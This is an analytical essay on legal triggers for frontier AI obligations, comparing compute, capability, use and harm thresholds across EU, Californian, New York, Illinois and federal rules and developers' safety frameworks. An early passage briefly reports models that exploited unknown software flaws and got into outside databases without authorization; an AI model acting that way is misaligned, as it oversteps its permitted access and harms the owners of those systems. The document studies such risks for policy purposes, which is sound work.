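# Triggers for frontier AI obligations: compute, capability, use and harm compared across incidents

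## What a trigger is and how to test one

In the regulation of advanced artificial intelligence, a trigger is a condition that, once met, makes an obligation apply to someone. The condition might be that a company has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or that a person has died. Voluntary promises have triggers too. Several developers have published documents of the form "if our model becomes able to do this, we will do that". So far the people drafting laws have mostly picked computing power, a choice they made when the dangers were still largely hypothetical. The dangers are no longer largely hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is applying its AI law, lists among the documented concerns models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and models that got into outside databases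 without authorization. We can now ask which triggers would have covered which harms.

The models at issue are general-purpose models that can write software, answer medical questions and translate. Researchers call them foundation models, and call the most capable ones frontier models. The cutoff for the frontier is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition that covers only models. Under both definitions, the cutoff moves whenever a better model appears, which makes them awkward to write into a statute.

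A developer trains such a model by having a computer process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model, and every answer to a user requires further computation. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). One NVIDIA A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that speed, ten thousand such chips would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in most American frontier laws and bills.

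The European Union and three American states have binding rules for frontier AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois joined them on 6 July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as working through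 transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. The federal government has only a voluntary scheme, under which companies may give it access to models before release.

### The trigger and the duty

Every rule of this kind has two parts, a trigger and the duty it switches on, and either can fail. If a dangerous model falls below the trigger's threshold, no duty arises. It is easier to overlook cases where the trigger works but the duty is inadequate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, so that a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own. Even if the developer is far above the threshold, duties that concern only how it handles its models would not address the theft. Moving the threshold would not help, so the duty would have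 to be rewritten. The trigger and the duty also need not apply to the same thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a statute could use a property of a model as its trigger and then regulate the company's risky conduct as a whole.

A scope trigger determines who is covered, and an event trigger makes a particular duty fall due for someone already covered. American workplace-safety law has both. Businesses with at most ten employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs, so hiring an eleventh person is the scope trigger. If a warehouse worker then breaks a wrist, that is the event trigger, and the employer must log the injury. The same injury at a firm of six may not trigger any duty.

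Frontier AI laws often use different kinds of fact for scope triggers and event triggers. Under SB 53, the scope trigger is a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus a company-size condition of $500 million in annual revenue. The event trigger for reporting is a "critical safety incident", which is defined mostly by harm done or threatened. A law can therefore be compute-based in its scope but not in its reporting duties.

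### Four kinds of trigger

| Kind | The fact that switches the duty on | Example | When someone can first know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Before training, as an estimate |
| Capability | Something the model is measured or judged able to do | It can give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Once there is a model to test |
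| Use | The purpose or setting of use | A bank has it decide loan applications | When someone plans or begins that use |
| Harm | Harm that has happened or is imminent | A death, or a large financial loss | When the harm occurs or is about to |

Compute triggers and capability triggers both depend on properties of the model. Together they are commonly called capability-based triggers, because compute matters only as a stand-in for what a model can do. Use triggers and harm triggers depend on effects in the world, so they are consequence-based.

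*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact, which is mainly how many people use it and for what. Enacted frontier laws have so far used properties of the developer, such as revenue, as company-size conditions attached to a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to make them the main trigger, for instance by covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of customary measures of company size, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek build influential models, while a headcount rule would cover very large companies that are only trying AI out. That objection has less force against a threshold based on AI spending.

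The "outcome-based thresholds" in Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sound like harm triggers, but in the terms of the table they are capability triggers. A developer names an outcome it regards as intolerable, writes scenarios in which somebody misuses a model to bring that outcome about, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable each scenario. The threshold can be crossed without anyone being hurt. The brief's "risk thresholds" are also not harm triggers. They are limits on estimated risk, expressed as a probability and a severity, and the Forum considers them hard to apply at present for lack of historical data.

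### The veto of SB 1047

The choice of trigger became a public dispute in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to be able to switch off models under their control and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

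The version of the bill that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this clause with the $100 million cost floor. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the old clause guarded against missing capable models as algorithms became more efficient, whereas the cost floor guarded against covering too many models as computing became cheaper.

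In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill targeted, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to the most basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it". He wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, which amounts to a use trigger. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not proposing to rely on harm triggers.

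Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener remarked that, by the governor's account, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* attributed the veto to lobbying and ambition. That may be true, but Newsom's argument has to be answered whatever his motives were.

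Heim and Koessler argue that training compute should serve as an initial filter and should generally not decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute has rare advantages as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and the companies that supply the computing power can verify it from outside. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny should then inform the safeguards. Other rules can deal with small specialized models, so they are not an objection to such a filter. Heim and Koessler also say that most AI requirements should not depend on compute at all.

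Mowshowitz also replies to the other half of Newsom's case. People can quickly put a sufficiently capable general model to any use, and if the developer publishes the parameters, nobody can enforce limits on how others use them. A rule triggered only by dangerous use may therefore take effect too late to prevent harm.

I find Heim and Koessler's reply stronger as a defence of compute thresholds than of SB 1047, which tied liability and a shutdown requirement directly to the threshold. Mowshowitz would say that the bill mostly required developers to write a safety plan and follow it. So they and Newsom disagree partly about how heavy a duty a crude trigger can justify.

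Later events fit that reading. Newsom commissioned an expert report, in which Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as a first screen. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine frontier AI frameworks, describes SB 53 as much lighter than its predecessor, centred on disclosure and with no shutdown requirement. Although Newsom had objected to the trigger, the duties changed most.

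Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* restates the governor's argument. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes a middle position, that a compute threshold is still a useful pre-screen but does nothing to govern what happens after training.

### Deciding whether a trigger caught an incident

An incident counts as caught only if the trigger applied to the actor, fired in time, and activated a duty relevant to the incident's cause.

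Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. Suppose the trading goes badly wrong. A compute trigger would have fired early, probably before training began, but if the resulting duty was to test for knowledge of weapons, it would not have addressed the trading losses. A capability trigger would fire only if someone had thought to define and measure the relevant skill. Whether a use trigger for financial services would fire depends on whether the law covers a company trading on its own account. A harm trigger would fire only after the losses had occurred.

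Bommasani and colleagues observe that different quantities become measurable at different times, and that a duty cannot sensibly require action before the relevant quantity is measured. For example, a developer that learns only after release that it is covered cannot be expected to have followed special practices for its training data. Reporting an incident cannot undo it, so for a harm trigger, firing "in time" has to mean firing soon enough to limit damage still under way or to prevent the next accident of the same type.

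Two further measures matter because the technology changes and companies respond to rules. Speed of adaptation is how quickly a trigger can follow new capabilities, and it depends partly on who may change the trigger. Under the final text of SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 onward, but changing the $100 million floor would have required a new statute. The EU can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Resistance to evasion is how hard it is to stay outside the trigger while doing what it was meant to cover. It depends largely on who decides whether the trigger has been met. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few decided that it did.

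A test of a trigger has to count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise the best trigger would be one that covers everybody. False alarms burden the regulator first. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress how little technical expertise governments have, and every harmless model that comes into scope uses up some of it. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about incident reports, warning that over-inclusive criteria in other fields have buried useful information in noise. False alarms also impose compliance costs, which weigh most on small firms, so legislators attach company-size conditions.

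### How far to trust the results

The three conditions are not equally easy to judge. Whether a trigger applied to an actor is in principle a matter of fact, though the facts are sometimes undisclosed. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that outsiders do not know whether several of OpenAI's well-known models crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. Timing can usually be settled by checking dates. Whether a duty bore on the cause is a counterfactual judgement, and reasonable people will differ. A company required to write a safety plan might have written a good one, a bad one, or a good one that its engineers ignored. The most anyone can say with confidence is that a duty was aimed at the cause of an incident, not that it would have prevented the incident.

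The sample is also a problem because it contains only disclosed incidents. The OECD's public AI incident monitor relies mostly on press reports, so it favors incidents that journalists find and consider newsworthy. Mandatory reporting would not fully fix this. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Developers also disclose little about what happens after release. They averaged 15 percent on downstream impact in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, their lowest score in any area.

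These gaps probably bias the results. Compute triggers will tend to look better than they are, because they cover large, closely watched developers, which are likely to be over-represented. Harm triggers will also tend to look better than they are, because an event usually becomes known when it hurts somebody or comes close to it. Triggers that prevent accidents will tend to look worse than they are, because accidents that never happened do not appear in any database.

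## Triggers based on training compute

Every frontier AI law enacted so far uses training compute to decide which developers it covers. Developers can estimate this single number with simple arithmetic, but deciding which compute to count is harder.

### Counting the operations

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the chips run a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

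training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Only active parameters, those that process a given token, count toward training compute. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token.

For a model with 2×10¹¹ active parameters and 2×10¹³ training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 2×10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ = 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little under a quarter of California's 10²⁶. The developer might then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. (The factor of six fits this stage badly, because much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which takes only forward passes.) If this stage uses 8×10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.04×10²⁶, which is over both thresholds. SB 53 adds the compute from later fine-tuning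 and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, as does the federal bill described below.

The example relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that observers put post-training, meaning everything after the initial run on raw text, at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. The share had been about 1 percent when governments first adopted compute thresholds, and many observers expected it to keep growing. An older way of counting would have missed post-training. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for counting training compute, and that published estimates usually cover only the final run on raw text.

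A developer can check the sum by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the operations each sustained per hour. At 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP a week each, ten thousand A100s would take about twelve and a half weeks to complete the 2.4×10²⁵ run. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on general-purpose models, provided that the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and records its assumptions. An error of that size makes no difference for a model at 2.4×10²⁵, but at 1.04×10²⁶ it could decide whether SB 53 covers the developer.

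### What goes into the total

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. If a developer merges the parameters of existing models, the compute used to train those models also counts. The Commission excludes safety testing and experiments that only inform staff. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. This technique, called distillation, offers an obvious way to stay under the threshold.

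Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases that are harder to settle. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated stretch count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute spent on running it count as training compute? If a model above the line discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the line, does the first model's compute count towards the successor's? The Commission exempts compute that helps only through lessons learnt "by humans", which leaves open what happens when a model learns the lesson. These questions can be answered, but states may answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

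### The lines and the duties behind them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold. It required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. It also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. When Lennart Heim described the order in April 2024, before his paper with Koessler, one model appeared to have crossed the biological threshold, and none was publicly known to have crossed the general one. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The biological threshold was meant to cover the small specialised models that worried Newsom, and none of the later rules in this table has a similar threshold.

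| Rule | Compute line | Company-size condition | What it switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption the developer can contest | None | Notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue ($500 million in SB 53), for the heavier duties only | Transparency and incident reports from everyone above the line; safety frameworks from large developers |
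| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, for two higher tiers | Transparency and incident reports; then frameworks and audits; then continuing outside assessment |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Tests for catastrophic risks, regular risk reports, independent evaluation |

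In Europe, a developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may then argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). In August, the Commission gained enforcement powers that include restricting access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose at a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists the lighter duties that begin there, such as having a copyright policy and informing the firms that build on the model.

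The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023 and has few defenders. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year in February 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update two months later. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the threshold appears to be unchanged. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025),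 a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the amendment to other problems, such as missing technical standards.

The three state laws are similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that their revenue condition applies only to "large" frontier developers. A small company that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It would not have to publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois also requires large developers to hire outside auditors.

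The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would turn this into three tiers. The lowest covers any company that has begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations. The middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, and the top tier at $5 billion plus $10 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, middle-tier companies would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and top-tier companies would also have to give a licensed outside body continuing access to assess them. Crossing the compute threshold would also expose developers of any size to a power much heavier than disclosure, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any model above it on a written finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could raise the compute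 threshold but not lower it.

The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on the same subjects. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed a compute threshold ten times lower than the one in the American laws, but no duty would apply unless a size condition also held. It also wrote that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

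### Why compute appeals to regulators

The argument for compute begins with scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase training compute along with data and parameters. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cautions that practical abilities track compute less closely than errors do, and sometimes appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP, when their scores rose well above chance. A regulator cannot tell from compute alone which abilities a model has, but can identify models larger than any before them, which are sensible ones to examine first.

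Heim's practical arguments are stronger. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so it can secure its systems before it has a model worth stealing, whereas a security duty that depended on test results would apply only after the model existed. A cloud company can check a customer's chip use without seeing the customer's data or code. And a developer that cut compute to escape the rule would get a weaker model if it used the same methods, whereas it could easily make a model score worse on a benchmark.

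Training compute also tracks cost. Suppose an NVIDIA H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, as Heim assumed in 2024, and sustains about a third of its peak speed, or 3.3×10¹⁴ operations a second. Then a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $15 million in computing and a run of 10²⁶ about $150 million, before staff, failed experiments and data. A 10²⁶ threshold exempts universities and almost every start-up even without a condition on developer size, but a 10²⁵ threshold does not, because a well-funded start-up can afford $15 million.

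Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the alternatives would be harder on small firms. A law based on dangerous capabilities instead of compute would require someone to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no danger. A trigger based on the number of users would work only after release. Unless legislators want to test every model, they need a cheap way to choose which ones to test, and critics of compute thresholds have to offer a better one than compute.

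### Why compute may track risk poorly

Dean Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) made the economic objection before his paper with Ramakrishnan. It contrasts compute thresholds with American banking law, which places heavier duties on banks with more capital. Such rules distort behaviour, but companies generally want to grow, so they still cross the thresholds. Compute, however, is a cost, and companies try to reduce it. A developer that can get the same model from half the compute will do so even without a law, and a threshold gives it another reason. Ball's example was a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters.

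Legislators then have two options, and Ball disliked both. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, it covers only the largest laboratories, which already test their models, while smaller firms soon reach the same abilities below it. If they leave the threshold alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. Ball was still willing to keep reporting requirements for the very largest runs, and Heim also treats crossing the threshold mainly as a reason for further scrutiny, so they disagree less than Ball's title suggests.

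Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, made the broader scientific case the same year in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can make a model more capable with little extra training compute. She preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, and an index combining compute with other measures of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly note that no research shows that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations. Most supporters of SB 1047 meant that figure as a rough marker for the generation of models after GPT-4.

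OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, days before Newsom's veto. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so part of its ability came from compute spent during use, which training thresholds don't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, and they cite a Microsoft paper, possibly mistaken, that put it at about 100 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model that size would need about 1.7×10¹⁴ training tokens to reach the threshold, eight times as many as in the worked example. They also ask whether a hundred such models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

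### What the lines catch and miss

Nobody has published a reliable count of models above each threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, reported 12 notable models above 10²⁵ in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) later reported more than 30. Both figures are second-hand, and the first may be lower because it covers only "notable" models. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would cross the threshold within months, which fits the larger figure better.

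Counts of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs are even scarcer, because developers seldom disclose their training compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives the clearest indication of the current frontier, putting the leading models at around 10²⁷. If that is right, these models used about ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one. The EU threshold must then cover many models far below the frontier, although their developers can contest the presumption.

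The best-known model that compute thresholds missed is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company released in January 2025, reporting results in mathematics and coding close to those of o1. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which according to its technical report has 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that comes to 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1's reinforcement learning would have had to use twice as much compute as all of V3's training to lift the total over 10²⁵ FLOP, and by DeepSeek's account it used a small fraction of that. One of the most capable models in the world was therefore below every general compute threshold that any government had adopted for frontier models.

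The DeepSeek case weakens the claim that training compute identifies the most capable models. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that new abilities appear first in very large models, since R1 followed o1. A regulator that had studied o1 closely would have known roughly what to expect from R1. But the compute threshold would have given it no power over DeepSeek, which published R1's parameters for anyone to download.

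A lower compute threshold would have covered R1, but also dozens of weaker models, and regulators short of technical staff would have had to deal with all of them.

### Covering companies instead of models

The $1 billion spending rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would make questions about models unnecessary. Their sample wording also covers a company that only plans to spend that much in the current year. They compare AI companies with banks and insurers, whose products change constantly, so American law mostly regulates the firm. A drug, by contrast, takes years to develop, and nothing the firm does makes it riskier after it ships, so the law requires approval for each drug.

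One advantage of a trigger based on company spending is that no duty has to depend on what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune, combine and update their models all the time, and a law that requires disclosures for each new one has to say which changes matter. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in whatever it is training, storing or offering. Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

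Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries, although courts already have ways of treating related firms as one. The second, which worries them more, is that if models well behind the frontier become able to help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders will not reach most of the people who have such models. They say they have no very good answer to this. A compute threshold has the same weakness, as R1 showed.

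A size condition that requires revenue can also exempt a company that ought to be covered, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model without earning any. For example, a laboratory might spend $2 billion a year, have no product or revenue, and have trained a model at 3×10²⁶ operations that only its own staff use. It would be above SB 53's compute threshold but have too little revenue to owe a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier requires both spending and revenue, so the laboratory would stay in the lowest tier despite spending several times the required amount. Anthropic's framework would cover it in full, because either spending or revenue is enough to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would have covered it before it trained anything.

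The opposite complaint, that the thresholds are too low, has come mainly from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In October 2026 he attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", because it treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. At the end of November he added that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

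Sacks is right that a compute threshold alone could cover start-ups, since many can afford a training run that costs around $15 million, and chips keep getting cheaper. But the framework Anthropic published in June would not apply to a start-up until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research, and by then few people would call it a start-up. Most of his complaint would be answered if the October draft keeps that condition, but he has a good case if the draft drops it.

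Supporters of the FRONTIER Act slightly overstate the opposite claim. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Congressman Scott Franklin praised the bill for sparing start-ups by tying coverage to research spending. That is true of the upper tiers, but the lowest tier depends on compute alone, so only the price of a 10²⁶ training run protects start-ups there, and that price will fall. An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, required $50 million in revenue even for the lowest tier. Sacks's description best fits the rule already in force in Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵ and companies of any size can be covered.

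## Triggers based on measured capability

DeepSeek's R1 stayed below every compute threshold, yet anyone who tested it on hard problems could see how capable it was. A capability trigger relies on such tests, regardless of how much compute went into the model. The most detailed examples are in safety frameworks, where developers publish their own thresholds and the safeguards attached to them. The Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common type in these frameworks. It regards them as a compromise because they track actual danger more closely than compute does and are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster.

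### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer first names a threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for a threat only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be one that people could not cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

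These criteria leave some dangers without a threshold. OpenAI put nuclear weapons on a lower-tier list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It left out persuasion because its risks did not fit the criteria. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* does cover harmful manipulation, so the same ability can trigger duties at one company and none at another.

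The developer then states what a model would have to be able to do to make the threat feasible. OpenAI worries about people who want to use a known pathogen but lack the skill, so a model reaches OpenAI's first biology threshold if it could help these novices.

The next step is testing, using what researchers call dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order slower work, such as probing by outside experts or studies in a real laboratory. Its biology tests cover the process from the first idea for a weapon to its release, including troubleshooting laboratory work. Anthropic's biology tests for Claude 4, released in 2025, included knowledge questions, long virology tasks and a trial of whether the model helped people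 plan how to acquire a weapon. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse to answer, because a refusal gives little evidence of a model's capabilities.

People then compare the results with the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff weighs the scores along with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, so a high score alone does not cross a threshold. If leadership decides that a model has reached the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have protections against misuse in place before release. At the level it calls Critical, it needs protections while it is still developing the model.

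### The thresholds for biology and cyberattack

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two biology thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April 2026 version, describes them as the points where models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The April version also introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

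| Developer | Biology | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it. Higher: it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons need | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known threats. Critical: the model helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat without human help | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
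| Google DeepMind | A critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, with a lower tracked level | A critical level |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe help to novices in nearly the same way, but they differ on experts. A model that makes a competent virologist much better at designing a new pathogen could reach OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's higher threshold requires the model to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in work on a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet.

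The missing cyber threshold is a bigger difference. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists dozens of hacking exercises in Anthropic's tests and notes that no formal threshold went with them. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic could therefore find that a model was an excellent hacker, yet the model would not cross any cyber threshold. Anthropic says its policy does not cover every risk it works on, so the model might still get safeguards, but the policy would not require them.

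To assess the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's staff and outside experts took several past high-impact attacks, estimated what each step had cost, and asked how far better AI could reduce those costs, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. For instance, if an attack cost $1 million and finding the flaw accounted for $600,000 of that, a model that made this step 90 percent cheaper would bring the total down to $460,000. The method shows which skills matter, since reducing the cost of an already cheap step makes little difference to the total.

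### Anthropic's judgements on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biology threshold, as it explained in the model's system card, the safety report released with it. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached its higher biology threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

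*CB Threat Models* summarizes how Anthropic applied the same pair of thresholds to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the lower threshold, because it gave specific and usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. It still considered the risk of catastrophe very low, though not negligible, with its safeguards in place. Those included classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and measures against theft of the model.

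Crossing the higher threshold would have had a limited effect. Anthropic promises to extend the same protections to more kinds of use, and to share warning signs and policy proposals with governments. The expensive measure, security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model, is among Anthropic's recommendations for the industry as a whole. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone, because a developer that paused while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. The policy guarantees an outside review only if a model crosses a separate threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. A biology judgement alone does not require a review, though Anthropic's oversight trust can ask for one.

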